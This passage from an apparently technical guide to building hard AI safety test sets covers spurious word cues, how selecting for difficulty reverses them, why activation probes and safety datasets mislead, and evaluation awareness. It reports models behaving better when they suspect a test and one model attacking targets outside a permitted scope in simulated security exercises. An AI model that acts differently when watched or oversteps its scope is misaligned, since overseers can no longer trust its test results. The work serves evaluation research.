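Gururangan and colleagues also split the SNLI test set by whether the hypothesis-only classifier was right. The best full model they tested, which read both sentences, scored 93.4% on the examples that classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. They concluded that full models relied heavily on the same cues as the classifier. Part of the gap might instead exist because the examples the classifier got right were also easier to solve by legitimate means, such as knowing that a dog is an animal.

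Gururangan and colleagues warned that trying to remove the cues by keeping only the examples the simple classifier gets wrong could create new ones. Most hypotheses containing "no" are contradictions, so the classifier gets those right and the filter removes them. In the remaining examples, "no" appears mainly in entailments and neutral sentences, so it becomes a cue that the label is not contradiction.

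### How selection reverses a cue

The same thing can happen when a curator collects a chatbot's mistakes. In the earlier example with "steal", the cue reversed completely, but in a more realistic example the reversal is incomplete. A trigger word, such as "kill" or "steal", makes refusal more likely whatever the request means. Suppose a pool has 1,000 harmful prompts, 80% of which contain a trigger word, and 1,000 harmless ones, 10% of which do. The filter model refuses 95% of prompts with a trigger word and 10% of those without, regardless of meaning.

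| Type of prompt | In the pool | Mistakes kept in the hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a trigger word | 800 | 40 answered |
| Harmful, without one | 200 | 180 answered |
| Harmless, with a trigger word | 100 | 95 refused |
| Harmless, without one | 900 | 90 refused |
| Total | 2,000 | 405 |

The hard set has 220 harmful prompts and 185 harmless ones. Trigger words appear in 18% of the harmful prompts and 51% of the harmless ones. Of the prompts with a trigger word, 30% are harmful in the hard set, compared with 89% in the pool.

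An absurd rule would call a prompt harmless if it has a trigger word and harmful if it doesn't. This rule is right on 15% of the pool but 68% of the hard set (275 of 405), where calling everything harmful is right 54% of the time. A developer who trained a classifier on half of the hard set and tested it on the other half might see a respectable score and ship a classifier that treats trigger words as a sign of safety.

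An odds ratio shows when this happens. In the pool, the odds that a harmful prompt contains a trigger word are 800 to 200, or 4. For a harmless prompt, they are 100 to 900, or 1/9. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 36. A ratio above 1 means that the word points to harm, and a ratio below 1 means that it points to safety. Selection changes the ratio as follows:

odds ratio in the hard set = odds ratio in the pool × (1 − h₁)/(1 − h₀) × s₀/s₁

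Here h₁ and h₀ are the filter model's refusal rates on harmful prompts with and without the word, and s₁ and s₀ are the same rates on harmless prompts. In the example, 36 × (0.05/0.90) × (0.10/0.95) is about 0.21, so the cue has reversed. If the word had no effect on the filter model's mistakes, both fractions would equal 1 and the hard set would keep the pool's cue. If the effect were smaller than in the example, selection could weaken the cue or cancel it.

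Even an accurate filter model can reverse a cue. Suppose a much better model refuses 99% of harmful prompts with a trigger word and 90% of those without. It also refuses 10% of harmless prompts with a trigger word and 1% of those without. It makes 47 mistakes on the 2,000 prompts, and the odds ratio among those mistakes is 36 × (0.01/0.10) × (0.01/0.10), or 0.36. The absurd rule that calls prompts with a trigger word harmless and the rest harmful would still be right on 64% of them. The cue reverses because the model's mistakes depend heavily on the word, which can happen even when mistakes are rare.

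The effect also appears in real data, but it is weaker. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, trained a simple word-based classifier on MultiNLI's 392,703 training examples. They picked out the 63,390 that it never classified correctly, or classified correctly and later got wrong. The table shows how often the hypothesis contained a negation word such as "not" or "never".

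| Examples | Contradictions with a negation word | Other examples with a negation word |
|---|---|---|
| All training examples | 31.5% | 10.4% |
| Hard for the word-based classifier | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| Hard for BERT | 14.2% | 12.3% |

The cue reversed slightly among examples that were hard for the word-based classifier, and almost vanished but kept its direction among those that were hard for BERT. Shared vocabulary between the two sentences, which normally indicates entailment, showed the same pattern. In a fact-checking dataset, negation words appeared in 16.4% of refuted claims and 1.2% of other claims before selection, and in 1.6% and 3.1% afterward. Selection therefore removed most of the original cue in these datasets, and the reversed cues were much weaker than in the invented example.

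*Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) tested how strongly safety systems react to single words, using requests from children for films and other media. Replacing one phrase with a word such as "explicit" or "naughty" significantly changed the models' behaviour. The paper treats the user's intent as fixed, but asking for an explicit film is arguably different from asking for a good one, so some of the change may have been appropriate. A fairer test uses alarming words in requests that are plainly harmless.

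### Word counts and activation probes

XSTest, a test of over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that use alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe prompts that use similar words.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested activation probes on XSTest's safe prompts in *False Sense of Security*. These probes are simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Developers like them because they add almost no computation. The probes wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of the safe prompts.

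Yet the same kind of probe had scored above 98% every time in the usual test. Wang and colleagues had combined one dataset of harmful requests with one of ordinary questions or instructions, trained a probe on 80% of the mixture and tested it on the rest. When they repeated the test with Naive Bayes, a decades-old method that adds up the evidence from each word or short phrase, it scored between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. A score of 98% on these mixtures is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises harm.

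Similar scores don't prove that the probes used the same cues, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous part of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", for example. In the reported tests, the probes classified only 8% to 37% of these new sentences as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the same sentences so that they no longer sounded like the original instructions, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the style of a harmful request as well as its vocabulary.

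The probes also did badly on datasets they had not been trained on. One probe for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.5% accuracy to 29.0% on HarmBench and 41.7% on AdvBench. These two widely used datasets contain only harmful requests, so the probe missed more than half of each.

Wang and colleagues found that the underlying models did much better when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, with accuracy between 96.5% and 100%. They take this as evidence that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use that knowledge. They may well be right, but the result is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. The test used AdvBench, HarmBench and two sets of ordinary instructions, and counting words also distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones very well in mixtures like these.

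*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports more favourable results for probes. Tsatsos trained them on XSTest itself, each time holding out one type of safe prompt together with the unsafe prompts that used the same alarming words. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier, so they were detecting something beyond the surface of the text.

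On a second collection, which included OR-Bench's hard prompts, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but carry the label "safe". Some of those labels may be wrong, as the earlier audit of OR-Bench's figures suggests, but probably not enough to explain rates this high. A probe's apparent understanding depends heavily on whether words in the test set reveal the label.

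Wu and Wei (2026) found that the words alone reveal the label in many public safety datasets. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, they wanted to measure how probes improve with more training labels, but on some of these datasets a probe scored almost perfectly after only 32 labelled examples. They had to build new datasets of closely matched prompts before they could see any gradual improvement.

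### When the source gives the label away

Safety researchers often get harmful prompts from one place and harmless prompts from another. Anything that identifies the source then also identifies the label, including the format of the text. If all the harmless examples are office emails and all the attacks are chat messages, a greeting and a signature are enough to identify an example as harmless.

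Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters with 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text, about 105,000 examples in all. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The main experiment trained probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The usual test mixes all the datasets, splits the mixture into five parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four. This gave an AUC of 0.996. The AUC fell to 0.912 under a stricter test, leave-one-dataset-out, in which each dataset is classified by a probe trained on the other 17.

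Three other models showed the same pattern:

| Model supplying the activations | AUC with mixed datasets | AUC with each dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

All four probes look almost perfect in the first column, so a developer could not use it to choose between them. The drop also varied a lot between datasets. The Llama probe's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. When HarmBench was the unseen dataset, the probe caught 42.8% of its requests.

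The make-up of the collection helps to explain the high scores. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text. Going by the published sizes and proportions, a classifier using only a prompt's source would be right about 90% of the time if it always predicted that source's more common label.

Fomin trained another classifier on the same activations to predict which dataset each example came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with a processed version of the activations that separates them into distinct features.

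None of this proves that the probes relied on the source. Datasets of emails and jailbreaks also differ in ways that matter for safety, so a good detector and a source classifier will use some of the same information. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUC barely changed, and Fomin explicitly doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. The gap also persisted among datasets that contained both attacks and harmless text, where knowing the source is less useful.

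Part of the fall may come from how the AUC is calculated. The AUC in the right-hand column pools results from many probes, one for each unseen dataset. If one probe gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUC drops even when each probe ranks its own examples well. But pooling can't explain why a probe misses more than half of HarmBench at a fixed threshold, a kind of failure that a user would notice.

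### Repeated wording in AdvBench and HarmBench

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, the two most widely used collections of harmful requests. They found blunt ones at the top, such as "steal", "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers seldom state their purpose this openly, so a model can score well by refusing anything that sounds criminal.

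Many of the requests were also near-duplicates of each other. Golchin and Wetter measured the similarity of every pair of requests within each collection, then did the same with an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-duplicate, compared with just over 6% of the mathematics problems. More than 45% still had one at the strict threshold of 0.95. In HarmBench, 16% of requests had near-duplicates, compared with 3.5% of its GSM8K sample.

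These copies weaken other results that use AdvBench. If a researcher splits the collection at random, many test requests will have a near-copy in the training data, and a classifier can label them correctly by memorizing the copy. That could account for some of the near-perfect scores in mixed tests.

Golchin and Wetter also report that attacks succeeded far more often after they removed the overt wording from the requests. If the requests stayed equally harmful, models that looked safe on these collections were responding largely to the wording. But removing the wording may also change what a request asks for, in which case some answers counted as successes would be less harmful than what the original request asked for. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI models and so has a commercial interest in finding fault with free datasets. Anyone can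 easily repeat the counts of duplicates, so they are more dependable than the change in attack success.

A frequent word reveals the label only if it is rarer among the harmless prompts. The word counts alone cannot show this, because both collections consist of harmful requests. "Steal" becomes a cue when a researcher adds harmless prompts from another source, such as a set of homework questions. The cue would be much weaker if the added prompts included questions about stealing a base in baseball.

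These cues also come from how people wrote the requests, not from a filter that kept the hard ones. If anything, such a filter would probably remove most of the bluntest requests. (Blunt wording may also let a model recognise that it is taking a test, which is a separate concern.)

### Five tests for a new set

A curator can check for most of these problems in a day or two with free software. The tests are most useful when the curator runs them on both the pool and the hard set.

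The first test is a word-count baseline, in which a curator trains a simple classifier on only the text of part of the set and measures how well it predicts the labels of the rest. Tsatsos compared four versions: single words, words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. The character version did best on XSTest, so it is worth including. A curator can also run partial-input baselines on whatever the prompts have in common. For example, if every prompt is a story followed by a request, a classifier should not be able to predict the label from the story alone. To test the format, the curator can train the classifier on prompts with every letter replaced by "x" and the punctuation, spacing and line breaks left in place.

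No particular score marks a dataset as faulty, because words such as "ransom" are legitimate evidence of harm. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) discusses a strict standard under which every label is equally likely whatever word appears, and explains that meeting it isn't enough because a model that can use single words can also use combinations of them. A more practical check is to read the 50 words that the classifier weights most heavily and look for ones that have nothing to do with harm, such as "step-by-step" and "please".

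One variation is to keep some keywords out of the training data. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that word-based classifiers do well on some standard safety benchmarks but get substantially worse when the test prompts contain keywords that were missing from training. A large drop in performance suggests the classifier had memorised particular words.

The curator can also check for a reversed cue by training the classifier on the pool and testing it on the hard set, with no prompt in both. In the worked example, the best rule a classifier could learn from trigger words in the pool, "word means harmful", is right on 85% of the pool and 32% of the hard set. A score well below chance means that the words still help predict the label, but selection has reversed the relationship. Wrong labels can produce the same result, so the curator should finish the label audit first.

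The second test, for sets that combine prompts from several sources, is a dataset-identity classifier, which is trained to name the source of each prompt. The curator compares its accuracy with that of always naming the largest source, then calculates how often a guess based only on the source would give the right label, as in the 90% figure above. Both results are needed, because easily identified sources don't reveal the label if each has the same mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. But if each source has only one label, even a moderately good source classifier is a warning that the prompts may reveal their labels. For a set from a single source, the curator can train the classifier to name the writer, template or language model that generated each prompt instead.

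The third test is leave-one-dataset-out, which means training a detector on every source except one, testing it on that one, and repeating this for each source. Each result should be reported separately, because an average can hide a source on which the detector fails completely. Related sources should be kept together, either all in training or all held out. Several newer collections borrow requests from AdvBench, for example, so a detector trained on them has already seen part of AdvBench. If a source has only harmful prompts, testing on it measures how many the detector catches but not how many false alarms it would raise, so the threshold has to stay fixed throughout. When a dataset has only one source, a similar test can hold out groups within it, as Nie and colleagues did when they kept some writers' examples out of training.

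This test measures how well a detector works when the source of the data changes, but that change may be larger or smaller than the one in actual use. Fomin notes that the result will be too optimistic if the datasets were built the same way. The test also doesn't measure how well the detector works against people who adapt their attacks to it.

The fourth test is to count near-duplicates. The curator calculates the similarity of every pair of prompts, counts how many prompts have a close match at several thresholds, and compares the counts with those for another collection of the same size. A person should read some of the matched pairs, because two prompts with opposite meanings can have a high similarity score. If there are many true duplicates, the curator should repeat the first test with each group of copies kept on the same side of the split. Copies shared between datasets can also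 spoil leave-one-dataset-out tests. In *Confidently Wrong*, a study of released detectors for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads), Biswas (2026) first searched for such overlaps and found none, so shared examples did not cause the differences between datasets.

Selection can concentrate duplicates just as it concentrates wrong labels. If a filter model fails on one prompt, it will probably fail on near-copies too. Thirty near-copies make up 0.3% of a pool of 10,000, but 15% of a hard set of 200. The set then contains less information than it would if every prompt were different. Suppose a model fails on 20% of 400 prompts. The margin of error is about ±4 percentage points if the prompts are all different, and about ±8 points if they are 100 prompts in four versions each.

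The last test compares each cue's association with the label before and after selection. *UNMASK* (2026) defines an association in terms of probability: a feature is a potential shortcut if the label has a different probability when the feature is present. One way to measure the strength of the evidence is the z-statistic, which *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) takes from earlier work by Gardner and colleagues. For a feature that appears in n prompts, it is

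z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where p is the share of those n prompts that are harmful and p₀ is the share in the whole set. In the worked example, 900 prompts in the pool contain a trigger word and 89% of them are harmful, against 50% overall, so z is about +23. In the hard set, 135 prompts contain one and 30% of them are harmful, against 54% overall, so z is about −5.8. The change of sign shows that selection reversed the cue. A z that was large and positive in both sets would point to the writing instead.

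A curator who checks thousands of words will find some large z-statistics by chance. With 5,000 words and no real associations, about 230 would have a z above 2 or below −2. Raising the cut-off to about 4.4 makes even one false alarm unlikely. The z-statistic helps show whether a cue is real, but it also grows with the number of prompts, so the odds ratio is a better measure of the cue's strength.

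This test can miss a reversed cue when the hard set is small. In the earlier example, the better filter model left 47 mistakes in which the cue was clearly reversed, but z for that set is only about −1.3, which could easily be chance. The curator would need a pool about ten times as large to be confident that the cue was reversed.

A word can be associated with the label in the data without a given model using that association, and *UNMASK* makes this distinction central to its method. To test whether the model uses it, the curator can change the word in some of the prompts without changing the request, then run the model on both versions several times. If "How do I kill a frozen program?" gets a refusal and "How do I close a frozen program?" gets an answer, the model is reacting to the word.

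## Checking whether hard prompts look like tests

The cues in the previous section help a system guess whether a prompt is harmful. Prompts with either label can also look like part of a test. "Write a tutorial on breaking into a car without getting caught" is harmful and "What is the most brutal way to murder a Python process?" is harmless, but few real users would phrase a request either way. A classifier trained to predict the labels would not learn this cue, because it appears in prompts with both labels. A chatbot might detect it, and if the chatbot behaves better when it detects a test, its failure rate on the set will be lower than in real use.

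Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a scheme from Needham and colleagues (2025) to describe three cues that models mention in their reasoning when they suspect a test. The cues are artificial details such as mock websites, resemblance to a benchmark the model remembers, and an inference about what the tester wants to find out.

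### Measuring recognition

The simplest method is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 37 open models and 500 chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' collection. The best model, Qwen3 14B, had an AUC of 0.714, while Needham and colleagues reported 0.819 for people. Thirteen of the 37 models did no better than chance.

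Some of the successful models were mostly detecting format. Nayan and colleagues also used a dataset in which tests and real requests each came in both a benchmark style and a casual style. On that dataset, the AUC of Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to chance, and the best open model reached only 0.622.

Larger commercial models can do much better on easier comparisons. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests. Its reasoning suggests that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. The conventional tests included competition mathematics and coding tasks, which differ from ordinary chat in many ways. GPT-5.2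 would probably be worse at distinguishing a hard safety prompt from real requests on the same topic.

A model may identify a test when asked, but its reasoning may not mention one during the task, so evaluators also search its chain of thought for signs of suspicion. On 15 tests for deception and sabotage, GPT-5.2 classified 99.99% of the transcripts as tests when asked, but its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 26.8% of them, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Nearly all of the mentions in the test transcripts came from one test about sabotaging safety evaluations, and eight of the 15 tests produced none.

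Evaluators with access to a model's internals can also train a probe to separate tests from real use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that such probes correctly classified existing safety tests from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tried probes on six open models, using real chats and prompts from an honesty test. Every model had at least one layer where the AUC exceeded 0.7, but at some other layers it fell below chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign that the model suspected a test, and the probe's score hardly helped predict which responses did show one. In most of the models, a random direction in the activations predicted this about as well.

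If a model rarely says that it suspects a test, this is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one. A probe that separates real chats from benchmark prompts is also weak evidence that the model recognises tests, because the probe may be detecting format, which usually differs between the two, as in the mixed datasets in the previous section.

### How recognition changes behaviour

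Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied 55 harmful prompts from FORTRESS, a safety dataset written in the style of jailbreaks. They chose the prompts that most often made Qwen3 32B mention a test, and generated 500 responses to each. The refusal rate was 34.7% when the model's reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it suggested that the user was testing the model's abilities, and 79.8% when it suggested that the user was testing the model's safety. Across all responses, the rate was 44.7%, ten points higher than among those that didn't mention a test.

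That ten-point gap doesn't cleanly measure how much recognising a test inflates the score, because a blatantly dangerous request may both look like a test and deserve a refusal, and some prompts produced far more suspicion than others. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore inserted a sentence about a test into reasoning that had not mentioned one. The refusal rate was 21.9 points higher when the sentence was about a test of the model's ability to refuse than when it was about a test of its ability to follow complex instructions. So what the model believes about the test affects its behaviour, but the experiment doesn't measure how it would behave with no suspicion.

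Telling a model outright that it is in a test gives mixed results. When Nayan and colleagues added a warning that a grader would assess the response, the average rate of harmful compliance across 35 models fell from 18.0% to 13.2% on 200 HarmBench requests. It fell further, to 12.2%, when they told the models that the situation was real. Both statements may simply have made the request seem more serious.

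The direction of the effect also depends on the model. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmful requests about 34 percentage points less often when its instructions announced a review by safety researchers, while Qwen3 235B refused 22 points more often. A curator therefore can't correct for test recognition by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

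### Results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic tried to weaken Claude Opus 4.6's internal signs of recognising a test, to see whether its behaviour changed. Staff recorded the model's activations after a sentence describing a simulated conversation for testing and after one describing an ordinary conversation. They took the difference between the two as a direction and suppressed it while the model worked. They also suppressed three other directions related to testing or fiction, and unrelated directions as a control.

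Suppressing the testing direction moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, in which another model runs and scores the conversations. The rate rose above the normal rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but stayed below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cooperation with misuse and obedience to harmful operator instructions increased most. Suppressing the other directions had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever direction the staff suppressed.

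Anthropic takes this as some evidence that Opus 4.6 would assist with misuse more often in real use than its scores suggest. It also suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the same caution would protect real users. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because suppressing the direction would increase misuse under either.

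The near-zero results are not conclusive either. In the blackmail test, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into words to look for signs that the model recognized the test without saying so. Suppression substantially reduced this unstated recognition, but the rate remained fairly high. That rate may be an overestimate, because a response counted if any of 50 sampled positions contained a hint of recognition.

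OpenAI reran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff on GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with another model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra also received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour, 34 against 73, a reduction of 53%. On tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. Stated awareness of a test therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still could.

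Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, found that the model said it recognised a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. OpenAI likewise cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere, and says readers should weigh those results alongside the findings on recognition.

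Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In simulated security exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it would act on real networks. But the institute notes that other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model's stated belief that its targets are fake is not much reassurance.

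### Whether selecting for difficulty makes it worse

No published study seems to have compared how often models recognize hard and ordinary prompts from the same pool as tests, so a link with difficulty is plausible but unmeasured. The nearest evidence is a test in which OpenAI selected the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted a forbidden shortcut in each. Astra reasoned about grading and oversight far more in this test than in the simulated coding work, largely because it wondered whether the task was deliberately impossible. That suspicion is natural when a task was chosen because almost nothing solves it. But OpenAI didn't report the same measurement for the easier ExploitGym tasks, so the extra suspicion could equally come from the subject or the setting.

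Whether hard prompts look like tests probably depends a great deal on how the curator finds them. Writers who repeatedly try to defeat a model may end up with requests no ordinary user would make, and a rewriter who makes every prompt more alarming may do the same. The overt wording in AdvBench and HarmBench shows that easy prompts can look contrived too.

Prompts drawn from failures in real use, such as those behind OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, should look more natural. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that its tests drawn from real traffic aren't recognisable as tests, but gives no figure. Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's difficult production prompts as a baseline for forecasting, but left them out when measuring whether models recognise prompts as tests.

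Filtering by failure can also remove prompts that a model recognises as tests. Suppose a pool has 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts, and the filter model recognises 30% of each as tests. On those prompts it is more cautious, so it gives fewer harmful answers and more needless refusals.

| Type of prompt | In the pool | Failure rate | Kept in the hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, recognised as a test | 3,000 | 1% | 30 |
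| Harmful, not recognised | 7,000 | 4% | 280 |
| Harmless, recognised as a test | 3,000 | 10% | 300 |
| Harmless, not recognised | 7,000 | 2% | 140 |

Selection lowers the share of harmful prompts that the model recognises as tests from 30% to about 10%, and raises the share of harmless ones to 68%. The harm test therefore becomes more natural and the over-refusal test more artificial, at least for this model. If the curator combines the two sets, 91% of the prompts recognisable as tests are harmless, so whether a prompt looks like a test helps predict its label. Both changes would reverse with a filter model that refuses less when it identifies a prompt as a possible test, as Opus 4.7 did.

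This filtering offers little protection when someone uses the set on a different model. Astra mentioned a test more than three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, so a prompt that passes an older filter model may still look like a test to its successor. A published hard set may also enter later models' training data, which would let them recognise it.

### Comparing failure rates at equal realism

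A curator can measure the problem directly by mixing the hard prompts with real ones:

1. Match each hard prompt with a real prompt that has the same label and a similar topic, language, length and number of turns. A company can use conversations from its own service, with permission and without personal details. Others can search WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024.
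2. Shuffle the prompts and ask several people, the model under test and at least one other model to estimate how likely each prompt is to come from a test. Hide the responses, because a refusal could itself suggest a test.
3. Calculate each guesser's AUC. A score near 0.5 means that the guesser can't tell the two groups apart. If the score is much higher, ask for reasons and look for cues in the format that are easy to fix.
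4. In separate conversations, run the model on every prompt several times without mentioning tests. Compare the failure rates of hard and real prompts that received similar realism ratings.

Matching by label matters because a guesser might otherwise call every dangerous request a test. The ratings should also cover the request as well as its setting. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that recognition depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. A request that nobody at a company would make can still look like a test, even if the company name and email address are convincing.

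Suppose the curator has 400 hard prompts and 400 matched real ones, and uses the ratings to divide them into two groups.

| Realism rating | Hard prompts | Failures | Matched real prompts | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a test | 240 | 24 (10%) | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Looks natural | 160 | 48 (30%) | 360 | 54 (15%) |
| Total | 400 | 72 (18%) | 400 | 56 (14%) |

At equal realism, the model fails on the hard prompts twice as often as on the real ones, although the overall failure rates differ only slightly. If the hard set had the same mixture as the real prompts, with 10% looking like tests and 90% looking natural, its failure rate would be 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%. Its actual rate is much lower because more of its prompts look like tests, and the model fails on those less often. These estimates are uncertain because the groups are small, and the 5% figure depends on two failures.

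The model might also fail less often on the test-like prompts because they are more blatant and so easier to refuse. To separate the two explanations, the curator can rewrite some of the prompts in a natural style and run the model on both versions. For example, in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes seven versions of each prompt that keep its meaning and level of risk, and a probe picks the one that looks most like real use. As with any rewritten prompt, people should then recheck the label.

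A model that has stopped mentioning tests may still behave differently in them, so checking for mentions isn't enough. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to use a harmless programming convention more often in tests than in real use. One model still used the convention 7 percentage points more often in tests after the researchers removed every detected mention of a test from its reasoning. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points.

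## Removing misleading cues from a dataset

When a check finds a misleading cue, such as the word "steal" predicting the label, a curator can delete examples until the link weakens, add examples that contradict it, or correct wrong labels that helped create it. Deleting takes the least work because nobody has to write or reread anything, but it has worked poorly on the safety data where researchers have tested it.

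### Filtering out the cue

Le Bras and colleagues presented AFLite, described earlier as a way to find hard examples, mainly as a way to remove misleading patterns, including ones that nobody has noticed. They first tried it on artificial data, in which points from two classes lay in concentric rings that no straight line could separate. They gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the class, which let a linear classifier succeed. AFLite removed many of those points. The task became hard again for the linear classifier, but a classifier that could learn curved boundaries still solved it.

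On SNLI, a version of RoBERTa given only the hypothesis scored 72.0% before filtering and 48.5% afterwards. Guessing would score about 33%, so the hypothesis probably still contained some information about the label, but much less than before.

Le Bras and colleagues also argued that models trained on filtered data do better on other datasets. They trained models on 182,000 of SNLI's 550,000 examples, selected with a milder filter, and compared them with models trained on the full dataset and on a random 182,000 examples. One of the tests, HANS, detects whether a model labels one sentence as following from another because the two share words. For example, "The judge who met the senator resigned" contains the words "the senator resigned" but doesn't imply them.

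| Test | All 550,000 examples | Random 182,000 | AFLite's 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, shared words | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, shared run of words | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, shared complete phrase | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| World knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Reasoning ("competence") | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Noisy text | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

The gains on HANS are large, although the 38.5% result varied by about 15 points between training runs. On the other three tests, models trained on the filtered data did about as well as those trained on the full dataset, with a third of the examples. Filtering also helped on Adversarial NLI, where accuracy rose from 58.5% to 65.1% in the first round but by less than three points in each of the other rounds.

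The results for photographs were less encouraging. Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to filter ImageNet down to 40% of its size and tested models on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult pictures. Their best model scored 10.4% after training on the filtered photographs, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on everything. Choosing photographs with AFLite rather than at random raised the score by 1.9 points, far less than the 12.1 points lost by discarding a random 60% of the data.

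In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried filtering on data much closer to safety work, 86,000 tweets that people had labelled as toxic or not. Classifiers trained on these tweets tend to flag harmless ones that contain swear words, mention a minority group or use African American English. Zhou and colleagues used several methods to choose which third of the training tweets to keep, including AFLite and the method from *Dataset Cartography*, which sorts examples by how confidently a model learns them. They then measured each classifier's false alarm rate, the share of non-toxic tweets it flagged.

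| Training tweets | Correlation of swearing with the toxic label | False alarms, swearing | False alarms, minority group named | False alarms, African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 64.7% | 10.2% | 16.8% |
| Random third | 0.67 | 67.2% | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| AFLite's third | 0.60 | 68.0% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| Hardest third | 0.58 | 62.0% | 6.3% | 13.7% |
| Easiest third | 0.77 | 60.3% | 5.9% | 19.5% |

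AFLite weakened the correlation between swearing and toxicity in the data, but the classifier trained on its selection raised no fewer false alarms than one trained on a random third. Training on the hardest third worked somewhat better. The easiest third had the strongest correlation but produced the fewest false alarms about swearing, so a weaker correlation in a dataset doesn't guarantee a fairer classifier. Zhou and colleagues also tested slurs, but their percentages imply that only about 14 non-toxic test tweets contained one, which is too few to support a conclusion.

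They then ran the classifiers on tweets whose authors had reported their race. The classifier trained on all the data flagged African American authors' tweets 1.74 times as often as white authors' tweets. The ratio was 1.59 after training on the subset selected by AFLite, 1.60 after training on a random third of the data, and 1.84 after training on the hardest third.

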